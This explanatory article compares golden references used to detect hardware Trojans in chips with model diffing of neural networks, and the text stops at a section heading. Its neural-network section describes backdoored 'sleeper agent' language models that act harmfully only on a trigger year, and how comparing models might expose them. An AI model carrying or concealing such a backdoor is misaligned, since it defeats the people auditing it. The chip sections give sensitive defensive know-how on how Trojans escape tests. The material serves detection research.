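# Golden references in chip security and model diffing in neural networks

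## What is a golden reference, and what is model diffing?

A golden reference is a chip, design or model that an inspector believes to be clean and uses as the standard for judging a suspect one. The term comes from hardware security, where inspectors look for hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuit that usually do nothing until a rare condition triggers them. Model diffing is a newer practice in artificial intelligence. Researchers compare the weights, internal activity or outputs of two neural networks, most often a model and the earlier version from which it was trained, to study how they differ. Both practices replace the hard question of whether an object contains anything malicious with the easier question of how it differs from a second object. The answer is only as useful as the inspector's knowledge of that second object.

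### How a chip reaches its buyer

Most companies that design chips no longer own a factory to make them. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour. A design house works out the layout, meaning the exact shapes of the transistors and wires, and sends it to an outside factory, or foundry, in a design file, typically in the GDSII format. The design file specifies which circuit cell belongs at each place on the chip. A cell is a small ready-made block, such as a logic gate, from a standard library. The foundry turns the file into masks, the stencils for printing the pattern onto silicon, and makes the chips. After packaging and testing, distributors deliver the finished parts to buyers.

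Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divide a chip's life into eight stages and conclude that an attacker can put a Trojan into the silicon at only three of them: design, manufacturing, and the integration step between the two, where the design house combines its own blocks with blocks from other firms. They regard the designer as the most dangerous insider. Someone who knows the circuit can choose a very rare trigger, whereas a manufacturer has to squeeze extra hardware into a finished layout, where it is easier to find. On their ten-point scale, a conspiracy of all the insiders scores 10. Without the manufacturer it scores 8, and without the designer 6. (The scale gives only an order of severity, so nothing hangs on the exact numbers.)

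Dorschel and colleagues point out that an attack during manufacturing needs only one person with access to the files, either a foundry employee or an outsider who intercepts the transfer. That person can replace one library cell with another, and the normal production line will then build the altered chip without anyone else noticing.

### Triggers, payloads and why tests miss them

The trigger is the part of a Trojan that responds to the attacker's chosen condition, and the payload is the part that does the damage. Jain, Zhou and Guin give a simple design in *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection*. The trigger is an AND gate, whose output is 1 only when all its inputs are 1, and the attacker connects those inputs to wires that rarely change value. The payload is an OR gate in the path of an ordinary signal. It passes the signal through unchanged while the trigger's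 output is 0, and forces the signal to 1 when the trigger's output is 1.

A trigger that needs a rare combination of signals is very unlikely to fire by chance. Suppose it needs eight wires to carry a 1 at once, and each wire does so in one clock cycle out of a thousand, independently of the rest. All eight carry a 1 together about once in 10²⁴ cycles, or once in roughly thirty million years on a chip running a billion cycles a second. An attacker who knows the combination can supply it in a single cycle. Other triggers are even harder to set off by chance. Jain and colleagues describe one with a counter, which requires the condition to occur many times, and one with a capacitor, which charges up only if a nearby wire switches unusually often.

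Even a small payload can give an attacker full control of a machine. In *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection*, Tehranipoor and Koushanfar describe an experiment in which King and colleagues modified an open-source processor so that an intruder could log in with full privileges and no password. The changes added less than 1% to the processor's logic.

Factory tests check for manufacturing faults, such as a wire stuck permanently at 0. Engineers derive the test patterns from the clean circuit's list of gates, so the patterns exercise the gates that should be there. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar note that a test covering 100% of such faults still guarantees nothing about Trojans. Jain and colleagues add that the foundry often runs the production tests itself, so an attacker there can see the patterns and design a trigger that none of them sets off. Taking a chip apart under a microscope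 gives much stronger evidence, but it destroys the chip, and a clean result does not clear the rest of the batch if the attacker altered only some of the chips.

### The two kinds of golden reference

An inspector who knows what a clean chip looks like, or how much power it draws, can notice extra or altered circuitry by comparison, without having to activate its rare trigger. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes golden references as "trusted designs or known-good chips", and the two are used for different measurements.

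A known-good chip, or golden chip, is useful for comparing side channels, which are physical quantities such as power use, delay or electromagnetic emission that reveal what a circuit is doing. The inspector runs the same inputs through the golden chip and the chip under test, then compares the readings. But even Trojan-free chips of the same design have small physical differences, called process variation, which can hide the effect of a very small Trojan. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar explain that repeating a measurement averages out instrument noise but not process variation, because the variation is in the chip itself.

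A trusted design file works well as a golden reference when the inspection uses images. The inspector photographs the layers of the suspect chip with an electron microscope and checks whether each position holds the cell specified in the file.

Either reference must be verified or assumed to be clean. For a golden chip, inspectors can measure a few chips and then dissect them to confirm that they were clean. A cheaper method is to test several randomly chosen chips and accept them all as golden if their results agree. This works only if the attacker altered some of the chips, because a Trojan in the mask would appear in every chip and the results would still agree. Trusting a design file means trusting the design house. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the finished design is benign, and explicitly exclude dishonest employees, subverted design software and malicious blocks from other suppliers.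 This is reasonable if the question is whether the foundry built what it received. But it leaves out the insider whom Rekhi and colleagues rank as most dangerous, and a Trojan added during design would be in the file, so every faithfully made chip would match it. Buyers of off-the-shelf chips typically have no golden design, according to *COVERT* (2026).

### What there is to compare in a neural network

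A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines as the numerical parameters that capture what the model has learned. A large language model has billions of them. It works on text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it carries a long list of numbers through a series of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the effect of one layer as a sum:

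new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

The attention step moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step transforms each token's list separately. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations, which change with every input while the weights stay fixed.

At the end the model gives each possible next token a score, its logit. A formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

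probability of a token = exp(its logit) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7. Two models can have the same most likely token but measurably different logits, so comparing logits can reveal differences that comparing finished text would miss.

Developers build such a model in stages. Pretraining on an enormous body of text produces the base model. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and pretraining accounts for much of that. Fine-tuning is further training on new data or a new objective, for instance to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and typically takes far less computing. It barely changes the weights. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes fine-tuned models as "remarkably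 close" to their pretrained versions. Developers also save copies of the weights throughout training, called checkpoints, and a few projects publish theirs.

A model can carry a backdoor, which is much like a Trojan in a chip. It is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Barez and colleagues describe a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally when the year in its context is 2023 and follows a harmful hidden policy when it is 2024. Researchers built it as a model organism, a model deliberately given a known flaw so that detection methods can be tested on it. Ordinary testing has the same weakness here as in the chip factory. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) write in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard evaluations test only the capabilities or dispositions their designers had in mind.

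The idea of comparing models to get around this goes back at least to 2018. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, credit it to the Clarity team at OpenAI and compare it to software review, where a reviewer reads only the lines that have changed since the last version (the "diff"). An auditor might likewise review a new model by looking at how it differs from one already in use. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* mentions another use, tracking how a single model changes during training.

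Barez and colleagues define model diffing as looking for differences in features (internal patterns that correspond to concepts) or in circuits (groups of components that jointly produce a behaviour). Current usage is broader. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares only logits, and Kempf and colleagues include methods that need only the two models' written answers. So the broad sense, covering weights, activations and outputs, is more useful.

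### When a reference works

A reference can support a verdict if it meets three conditions. It must be clean. The suspect ought to match it, so that a difference needs an explanation. And benign differences between the two must be smaller than the difference the inspector is looking for.

In an invented example, chips of the same design draw 100 milliwatts in a fixed test, plus or minus 1 milliwatt from process variation, and a Trojan adds 5 milliwatts. Two clean chips differ by at most 2 milliwatts, while a clean chip and a Trojan chip differ by at least 3, so an inspector who flags any difference above 2 will always be right. In each remaining row of the table, one condition fails and the inspector uses the same rule.

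| Reference | Suspect | Reference reading (mW) | Suspect reading (mW) | Difference (mW) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, same design | Clean | 100.4 | 99.7 | 0.7 | Correct pass |
| Clean, same design | Trojan | 100.4 | 104.9 | 4.5 | Correct alarm |
| Has the same Trojan | Trojan | 105.2 | 104.9 | 0.3 | Missed Trojan |
| Has the Trojan | Clean | 105.2 | 99.7 | 5.5 | False alarm |
| Clean, but an older design that draws 5 mW more | Trojan | 105.4 | 104.9 | 0.5 | Missed Trojan |
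| Clean, same design, but variation is 4 mW either way | Trojan | 101.5 | 102.0 | 0.5 | Missed Trojan |
| Clean, same design, but variation is 4 mW either way | Clean | 101.5 | 97.0 | 4.5 | False alarm |

A more tolerant rule would not fix the errors in the last two rows. To pass every clean chip, the inspector would have to allow differences of up to 8 milliwatts. The highest possible draw for a Trojan chip is 109 milliwatts, only 7.5 above this reference, so every Trojan would pass too. In general, if power draw varies by up to s in either direction and a Trojan adds d, a single reading reliably separates Trojan chips from clean ones only when d is more than four times s.

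Models meet some of these conditions better than others. Copying a file of weights involves no process variation, so unaltered copies of a model are identical, and checking them for tampering is easier than inspecting a chip. But model diffing usually compares models that are meant to differ, such as a fine-tuned model and its base. The researcher has to separate the changes the developer wanted from any the developer did not want or did not disclose. Lindsey and colleagues hope that fine-tuning makes a small set of changes and leaves most of the model as it was, which would keep the list of changes short enough to read. Barez and colleagues caution that the model's internal representation of a concept can shift during fine-tuning, which may make an old feature look like a new one.

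Even a precise comparison cannot show that the reference is clean. A difference of 4.5 milliwatts appears twice in the table, once because of a Trojan and once because of uneven manufacturing, and it would still be 4.5 if the inspector had mixed up which chip was the reference. The comparison shows only that two things differ. To judge one of them by that difference, the inspector needs a reason to trust the other, and that reason has to come from outside the comparison. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) similarly says that interpreting physical inspections of chips without a trusted baseline becomes "subjective and error-prone". For a chip, the reason might be a dissection or a design house's confidence in its own file. It is much less obvious what would justify trusting a base model or an earlier checkpoint.

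## How well does a golden reference expose Trojans in chips?

In *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*, Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) showed how a few dissected chips can serve as the golden reference for a whole batch. Jin and Makris call the paper "a significant milestone" in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*.

### Fingerprinting a batch by its power use

The inspector takes a few chips from the batch, runs a fixed set of inputs through them and records each chip's power use over time. These recordings give a fingerprint, made up of the average power trace and a statistical description of how individual chips vary around it. The inspector then dissects these chips, which destroys them, and checks them against the design. If they contain no Trojans, the fingerprint serves as a golden reference. The inspector can then test every remaining chip without damaging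 it, by running the same inputs and statistically comparing its power trace with the fingerprint.

Using several golden chips helps because it shows an inspector the middle of the normal range. A Trojan's extra power draw then has to exceed only twice the process variation to be detected. With a single golden chip, it has to exceed four times the variation, because that chip might be at one end of the range. But a small Trojan in a large circuit draws far less than even the lower threshold, and Agrawal and colleagues found that simple comparisons of power traces were inadequate.

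Their solution was the Karhunen-Loève expansion, a way of splitting a varying signal into separate patterns. Let x be the list of power readings from one chip, one for each moment of the test, and m the average list for the clean chips. The expansion writes the chip's deviation from the average as a sum:

x − m = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Each v is a fixed pattern over time, and each a is a number for how strongly this particular chip shows that pattern. The patterns come from the clean chips. They are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, a table of how the readings at every pair of moments vary together. With this choice, the numbers a₁, a₂ and so on are uncorrelated across clean chips, and the variance of each one is the matching eigenvalue, λ. Some patterns have a large λ, because process variation produces them all the time. Others have a λ close to zero. A Trojan that adds an extra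 trace t shifts each number by v · t, so it stands out in any pattern for which

|v · t| ÷ √λ

is large. The inspector therefore looks for the Trojan in the patterns that clean chips hardly show.

Suppose a tester measures a chip's power at only two moments. Process variation changes the readings by up to 4 milliwatts, but it changes both almost equally, because a chip with slightly leaky transistors draws more power all the time. The gap between the two readings therefore varies by only 0.1 milliwatts from chip to chip. If a Trojan adds 1 milliwatt at the second moment, it could not be detected from either reading alone, but the gap would change by ten times as much as process variation can explain.

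Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on simulated circuits for RSA, a widely used form of encryption. According to Jin and Makris, the Trojans took up between 0.01% and 1.4% of the main circuit's area, and random changes to the cell library imitated three levels of process variation. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that signal processing can detect Trojans three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the circuit around them.

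These results are impressive, but they come from power simulations of fairly small circuits. Jin and Makris judge the method useful when the Trojan is relatively large and process variation is relatively low, and warn that it can miss small Trojans when variation reaches ±7.5%. One of their Trojans is a comparator equivalent to four NAND gates, or about 16 transistors. On a chip with a hundred million transistors, that is 0.000016% of the total, a share hundreds of times smaller than that of the smallest Trojan in the RSA experiments. Agrawal and colleagues expected that finding smaller Trojans in chips of that size would require engineers to design the chips differently.

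Jin and Makris looked for small Trojans by measuring path delays. A few extra gates barely change a chip's total power, but they can noticeably slow the path they sit on. In a simulated encryption circuit, Jin and Makris recorded 10,432 delays per chip, one at each of 64 outputs for each of 163 input patterns. For each output, they compressed the delays to three numbers, using a close relative of the Karhunen-Loève method, and drew the tightest convex shape around the results from 990 clean chips. A chip was suspect if it fell far outside at least one of the 64 shapes. With 7.5% variation, the method caught every chip whose Trojan altered a signal, including Trojans that occupied 0.13% of the circuit. Jin and Makris thought it needed more work for Trojans that only read signals, because these add less delay.

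The number of clean chips limits how many patterns of process variation the inspector can find. Ten chips can reveal at most nine, and they provide no evidence about variation in any other direction. Even with 990 chips, Jin and Makris found that going from three numbers per output to four put most of the clean chips on the surface of the shape. All 990 were simulated. In a real inspection under their procedure, the inspector would have to reverse-engineer the reference chips to prove them genuine.

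### Comparing photographs with the design file

Checking a chip against its design file avoids the need for a population of clean chips. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) did this with four real chips, made with technologies from 90 down to 28 nanometres. A Red Team planted changes, and a Blue Team had to find them without knowing where they were.

The Red Team altered the design files because nobody can add a Trojan to a finished chip. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that Thorben Moos had designed the chips during doctoral research, so the team had both the original files and the finished chips. The changes were therefore in the references rather than the chips, but the comparison works the same way in both cases.

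Each file received ten changes. In four places it specified filler, a cell that takes up space without doing any logic, where the chip had a working cell. To the Blue Team this looked like an added cell. In the other six places the file specified the wrong logic cell, which looked like a replacement. (One slide from the team's talk reverses these numbers, but the results table agrees with the dataset's own record, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, which gives four and six.)

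The cells lie in the lowest layer of a chip, under the wiring. The Blue Team therefore worked from the back, milling and etching away the silicon before photographing the exposed layer with a scanning electron microscope. They stitched thousands of overlapping images together and aligned them with the coordinates in the file. Small stitching errors had distorted the combined image into a slight trapezoid, so scaling and rotation were not enough to align it.

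The Blue Team's software looked for added cells by searching the filler areas for vias, the vertical connections that show up as bright spots in working cells. It looked for replaced cells by comparing each cell with a template, which was a photograph of another cell on the same chip that had the same label in the design file.

| Chip | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Share of alarms that were real | Microscope time |
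|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6.8% | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 62.5% | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 40% | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 1.9% | 36 hours |

In all, Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes among about 3.4 million cells. The software itself took two to five hours per chip. The three changes they missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, where the images were noisier and the features smaller. Dirt also caused problems, because a single hair or speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells on that chip, according to the university.

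On the 28 nm chip, the software raised 367 alarms, of which 7 were real. It wrongly flagged only about one in 4,000 unaltered cells, but the chip had nearly 147,000 unaltered cells for each altered one, so there were about 51 false alarms for every real find. If the Red Team had changed one cell instead of ten, the software would still have raised about 360 false alarms and found at most one real change.

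The alarms are still very useful because an analyst can look closely at 367 photographs, but not at a million and a half. A flagged cell had a one in 52 chance of being altered, compared with one in 147,000 for a cell picked at random. But the number of alarms doesn't show whether a chip was altered, since an untouched 28 nm chip would presumably set off about 360 as well. To find out, an analyst has to examine the flagged cells, and this works only if a replaced cell looks different from the right one.

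Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias and averaged up to 50 examples of each cell type to build a reliable model of it. Their software flagged a cell if another type fitted it better than the type in the design file. It found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first team had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip, but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip because the software misidentified bright blemishes as vias. Neither method is better in every case, so an inspector would do well to have both.

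The harder problem is that the Red Team chose its replacements at random, whereas an attacker who knows the cell library would pick cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells in the 28 nm library that have different functions but indistinguishable patterns of vias, and one such pair in each of the 90 and 40 nm libraries. Most of these pairs were logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and a cell that inverts it. In a layout the researchers never manufactured, swapping two such cells was enough to make a small processor treat every program as fully privileged.

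So the count of 37 out of 40 measures how well the method finds careless replacements. Given the better analysis, it probably understates the detection rate for those, and it probably overstates the rate for replacements made by an expert attacker. Designers can prevent unnoticed swaps by avoiding the look-alike cells, which added only 0.013% to the area of the 28 nm processor.

### What a few clean chips prove about the rest

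Jin and Makris, and Jin and Sullivan in *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, point out that finding no Trojan in a dissected chip does not guarantee that the unopened chips are free of Trojans.

How much it does suggest depends on how many chips the attacker altered. If a fraction f of a large batch contains the Trojan and the inspector dissects n chips at random, the chance that all of them are clean is

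(1 − f)ⁿ

If one chip in ten is altered, an inspector who dissects ten chips has a 35% chance of missing the Trojan. If one in a hundred is altered, that chance rises to 90%, and the inspector would have to dissect 299 chips to have a 95% chance of opening at least one altered chip. The four chips in the Red Team experiment took an average of about 36 hours of microscope time each. At that rate, one microscope running day and night would need about fifteen months for 299 chips and about four years for a fingerprint based on 990 dissected chips.

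This may overstate the danger. *An On-Chip Technique to Detect Hardware Trojans and Assist Counterfeit Identification* (Lecomte, Fournier and Maurine) assumes that attackers necessarily insert Trojans into whole production lots, never into a single device. That is plausible for a change to the masks, and thoroughly dissecting one chip could then expose the whole lot.

A trustworthy factory gives less assurance once the chips have left it. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, by Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, notes that someone could still slip altered chips into the supply chain. It mentions the broker VisionTech, which US authorities charged in 2010 with selling fake chips, many of them meant for safety-critical and military systems. Those chips were counterfeits rather than Trojans, but they would have reached buyers by the same route.

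The fingerprinting method dissects some of the chips and compares the rest with a fingerprint. If every chip has the Trojan, the dissection should reveal it. If only some do, and the dissected chips happen to be clean, the infected ones should fail the comparison. To get past both checks, an attacker needs a Trojan that is in only part of the batch and does not disturb the readings.

### Dormant Trojans with normal readings

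Jin and Sullivan built a Trojan of the second sort. Chip designers often save energy by cutting power to unused blocks, and a Trojan can be switched off the same way until its trigger arrives. While it is off, there is very little for a power fingerprint to detect, however large the Trojan is.

Their test circuit generated pseudorandom numbers with eight rows of registers, and the Trojan was one more row, making it far larger relative to its circuit than the Trojans in the RSA experiments. They simulated 200 clean chips and 200 with the dormant Trojan, and measured average power at nine points under six operating conditions. Even after a statistical analysis much like the one described above, all the chips with the dormant Trojan fell inside the trusted region, mixed in with the clean chips.

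The simulation made the Trojan rather easy to hide because it allowed ±15% process variation, twice what Jin and Makris had treated as roughly the upper limit. But Jin and Sullivan also had real chips made, 18 clean and 18 with the Trojan, and when the Trojan was dormant, the power readings of the infected chips completely overlapped those of the clean ones.

These results do not rule out every golden-chip comparison. The readings were averages, which discard the timing information that Agrawal and colleagues relied on. The Trojan also had to connect to an ordinary signal path to replace its output, so a delay test might have detected it. An electron microscope would show the extra row whether or not it had power. *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans* (Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) proposes detecting inactive Trojans by transmitting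 a signal at the chip and studying the reflection, which depends on the circuit's electrical impedance.

When Jin and Sullivan activated the Trojan, 16 of the 18 altered chips showed a measurable jump in power. A chip with an active Trojan could still draw less power than another chip whose Trojan was inactive, so comparing different chips remained unreliable. Comparing a chip with its own earlier readings worked much better, and Jin and Sullivan proposed an on-chip monitor based on this method. It is one of several approaches that need no golden chip.

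### Changes below the visible layout

Imaging can also miss some Trojans. Transistors work because manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to particular regions of the silicon. The type of dopant determines whether a region conducts through negative or positive charges. Becker and colleagues showed that an attacker at the foundry can change what a gate does by changing only the dopants in a few existing transistors. This leaves the wires and the outlines of the transistors unchanged, so a photograph of the layout will still match the design file.

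They applied the idea to a random number generator modelled on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. An attacker guessing a 128-bit output of the original would face 2¹²⁸ possibilities. The altered version lets the attacker reduce this to 2ⁿ, for an n of their choice. At n = 32 that would leave about four billion, few enough for an ordinary computer to search. Everyone else would still see numbers that looked random. The altered design passed its built-in self-test and the standard randomness tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

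Becker and colleagues described the Trojans as resistant to fine-grained optical inspection and to comparison with golden chips. The claim about golden chips is harder to assess, since it depends on which side channel the inspector compares and how much the changed gates affect it. They qualified the claim about optical inspection, writing that a dedicated laboratory setup might identify the dopants, although this seemed impractical for a design with millions of transistors.

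Dorschel and colleagues cite 2014 work by Sugawara and others on making dopant differences visible in an electron microscope. The dopant changes are therefore detectable in principle, and the remaining obstacle is imaging an entire chip. Dorschel and colleagues expect that uniform, dopant-sensitive images at that scale would be extremely expensive, because they would require more careful preparation, longer microscope sessions and more sacrificed chips. They recommend electrical and power tests together with targeted dopant imaging where it is available, though for the imaging the inspector must already have some idea of which part of the chip to suspect.

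## What do chip inspectors do when no chip can be trusted?

Golden chips are often impossible to get. *LASCA* (Vakil, Behnia and colleagues, 2020) points out that only one or a few foundries can make the most advanced chips, and a buyer may trust none of them. Paying a trusted foundry for a small batch usually costs too much. Even if the buyer does, manufacturing processes differ so much between foundries that a clean chip from one can't serve as a reference for chips from another.

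Researchers have therefore developed golden-free methods, which look for Trojans without a known-clean chip. These methods still compare the suspect chip with some reference, and the choice of reference determines which Trojans they miss.

### Comparing one part of a chip with another

*Self-Referencing* (Du, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2010) uses one region of a chip as the reference for another. Much of the process variation affects a whole chip at once, so the ratio between two regions' currents hardly changes from chip to chip.

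The inspector first divides the circuit into regions, such as the adder and the subtractor in an arithmetic unit. For each region, software chooses test inputs that keep that region busy and the rest of the chip quiet, and the inspector measures the supply current. The inputs also drive rarely used wires to their rare values, so that a Trojan's trigger circuit is more likely to switch and draw current. The payload does not have to fire. The "slope" between regions i and j is

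Sᵢⱼ = (Iᵢ − Iⱼ) ÷ Iᵢ

where Iᵢ is the current of region i. If nᵢ gates switch in that region and each draws a current c, which varies from chip to chip, then Iᵢ = c·nᵢ and c cancels out:

Sᵢⱼ = (c·nᵢ − c·nⱼ) ÷ (c·nᵢ) = (nᵢ − nⱼ) ÷ nᵢ

In the invented example below, currents vary by 10% either way between chips, and a Trojan in the subtractor adds 0.3 milliamps.

| Chip | Subtractor current (mA) | Adder current (mA) | Slope |
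|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, typical | 10.0 | 8.0 | 0.200 |
| Clean, high current | 11.0 | 8.8 | 0.200 |
| Clean, low current | 9.0 | 7.2 | 0.200 |
| Trojan, low current | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.226 |

The infected subtractor's slope is 13% too high, but its current alone would not look suspicious, because the 9.3 milliamps it draws is within the clean range of 9 to 11.

The random differences between transistors in a real chip mostly average out when enough gates switch together, and 50 gates were enough in the simulations. Gradual differences from one side of the chip to the other do not average out, so it helps to compare neighbouring regions. Since the inspector does not know where a Trojan might be, the method compares every pair of regions and adds up the squared differences between the measured slopes and those of a typical clean chip.

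Du and colleagues simulated Trojans that took up less than 0.01% of the circuit's area, while the transistors' threshold voltage (the voltage at which they switch on) varied by up to 20%. The method detected 94.1% of infected arithmetic units and falsely flagged 0.9% of clean ones. For digital filters, it detected 93.4% of infected ones and falsely flagged 2.3% of clean ones.

However, a slope of 0.226 is suspicious only if you know it should be 0.200. Du and colleagues take the alarm threshold from either "extensive simulations" or chips known to be golden, and their hardware test used golden chips. They loaded a processor design onto ten FPGAs, chips that users can configure after manufacture, and added a Trojan to two of them. They set the threshold using the eight clean chips, and both infected chips exceeded it. Two clean chips were also tested and passed, but they must have been among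 the eight used to set the threshold, so this is weak evidence about false alarms.

If every chip carries the same Trojan, a threshold from simulation still works, because the simulated circuit is clean. Inspectors would miss the Trojan if they used a threshold measured on chips from the same batch.

Vaikuntapu, Sahula and Bhargava (2022), in *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection*, compare parts of the chip that should behave alike. Two signal paths built from the same types of gates speed up and slow down together from chip to chip, so plotting one delay against the other gives a straight line. An extra gate on one path moves the chip off the line. In simulations of nine small circuits, even the worst pair of paths in each circuit caught at least 99% of infected chips and falsely flagged at most 3% of clean ones. Some designs had no matching path,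 so the researchers added gates to create one, which increased the area by up to 14.2%. A design house would have to plan for this before manufacture.

Vaikuntapu and colleagues derive their threshold from simulations that use the foundry's own model of its process variation, even though the foundry is the suspected attacker. A dishonest foundry could exaggerate the variation to get a looser threshold. It could also add the same gate to both paths in a pair, which would keep their delays matched. The paper puts an attacker's chance of finding the right pair at about five in a million or less, but this assumes the attacker guesses at random. The procedure picks the matching paths that lie closest together on the layout. The foundry has the layout, so it could probably work out the pairs if it knew the procedure.

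### Predicting how a clean chip would behave

Inspectors can also calculate the fingerprint that golden chips would have given. Liu, Huang and Makris (2014), in *Hardware Trojan detection through golden chip-free statistical side-channel fingerprinting*, start from a trusted simulation of the design. They combine it with readings from process control monitors, small test structures that foundries usually place on the chip or in the strips between chips on the wafer. The monitors show how the manufacturing process turned out, and statistical modelling extends the prediction to rare but uninfected chips. Using measurements from two infected versions of a real wireless encryption chip, they compared the predicted fingerprint with one learned from golden chips and found it "almost equally effective".

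A Trojan in every chip does not affect this prediction, because the simulated design is clean. But the foundry also makes the monitors, so the inspector has to assume the foundry has not tampered with them. Vakil and colleagues add that the monitors are too few and too imprecise to show how different gates and wires behave.

The LASCA method uses path delays and treats every path on the chip as a monitor. The method assumes that the foundry has put the Trojan in all the chips. Design software predicts how long a signal should take along each path, and a tester measures the actual delay by raising the clock frequency until the path fails. The predicted and measured delays differ even on clean chips, partly because foundries keep improving their process after they publish the model used for the predictions.

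A small neural network learns to correct for this. It takes 48 facts about each path, such as the number of gates and the length of the wiring, and estimates how far the measured timing will differ from the prediction. The inspector then averages each path's measurements over many chips and flags the path if the remaining discrepancy exceeds four standard deviations of the network's usual error.

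Although the network learns from the suspect chips themselves, a Trojan has little influence on the general correction because it touches only a few of the thousands of paths. Vakil and colleagues put up to 40 infected paths into training sets of 4,000 to 21,000 paths and found no loss of accuracy.

All the tests were simulations. The alarm threshold was 27 to 39 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), while a typical extra gate adds about 45. Depending on the circuit and the speed of the chips, the method flagged 80% to 89% of the paths with a Trojan payload and 0.11% to 0.39% of the clean paths. It found fewer triggers, which add less delay. An inspector needs to catch only one of a Trojan's connections, so the detection rate for whole Trojans could be higher. But even a false alarm rate of 0.15% would produce about 15 false alarms among 10,000 clean paths.

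LASCA would do worse against a Trojan in only a few chips. A gate that adds 45 picoseconds of delay to one chip in a hundred raises the average delay by 0.45 picoseconds, far below the threshold.

### Sorting measurements into groups

An inspector with no usable simulation can use software to sort unlabelled measurements into clusters of similar readings. Nguyen, Yilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *A Novel Golden-Chip-Free Clustering Technique Using Backscattering Side Channel*, did this with radio signals reflected off the chips. They loaded a clean or an infected circuit at random onto each of 100 FPGA boards. Their software sorted every board correctly for nine dormant Trojans, and still did so when they shrank a Trojan's trigger to 0.19% of the circuit.

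The inspector must then dissect one chip from each cluster to find out which cluster is clean. If one chip in a hundred is infected, two dissections might be enough, instead of the 299 that random sampling would need. The experiment did not test such a lopsided batch, though. Random loading presumably put dozens of boards in each group, and a lone infected chip would be harder to recognise as a separate group.

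If every chip has the Trojan, a case Nguyen and colleagues call "full insertion", the software should find a single cluster, just as it would if every chip were clean. Only the dissection can then reveal the Trojan.

*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, published in February 2026, avoids this difficulty by clustering many readings from a single chip. The inspector runs a series of inputs and records the chip's electromagnetic emission for each. Software turns each recording into an image of how its frequencies change over time, extracts features with an image-recognition network and reduces them to a single number. It then fits bell curves to these numbers, with each curve representing a cluster. A clean chip should produce one curve, while a Trojan that switches on for some of the inputs should produce a second. The software labels the largest cluster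 "normal" and dismisses any with less than 2–5% of the readings as noise.

This method works whether or not other chips have the same Trojan, but the Trojan must switch on during the test and must not be on all the time. The researchers tried the method on four Trojans in an encryption circuit and supplied the triggers themselves. One Trojan responded to a single value of a 128-bit input, which an inspector choosing inputs at random would almost certainly never try.

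The decision rule also seems poorly suited to the Trojans it is meant to detect. It labels a chip "not suspicious" if less than 20% of the readings are abnormal, but the researchers expect that a triggered Trojan may appear in only 2–5% of them. The single-value Trojan was active in 106 of 1,000 encryptions, but the abnormal cluster held about 21% of the readings, so roughly half of that cluster apparently came from encryptions where the Trojan was inactive. If the software had sorted the readings correctly, the abnormal share would have been 10.6% and the chip would have passed.

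*Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026), a companion paper from January by the same two researchers, deals with Trojans that never switch off. They analyse the emissions at several time resolutions and count the clusters at each. They hypothesise that the count changes with the resolution in a clean circuit, because each resolution brings out different operations, while a Trojan's constant signal keeps the count low and steady. One Trojan in one encryption circuit behaved this way, with the count settling at about three over the middle range of resolutions.

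This evidence is thin, and the method has no fixed threshold for what counts as too steady. Tahghigh and Salmani could see the contrast because they compared the infected circuit with a clean version, but an inspector without a golden chip would have only one of the two curves.

### When the design itself is suspect

Every method that relies on simulation needs a clean design. But the blocks that design houses buy from other firms often come as source code in a hardware description language, and if the supplier has hidden a Trojan in the code, the simulation will contain it too.

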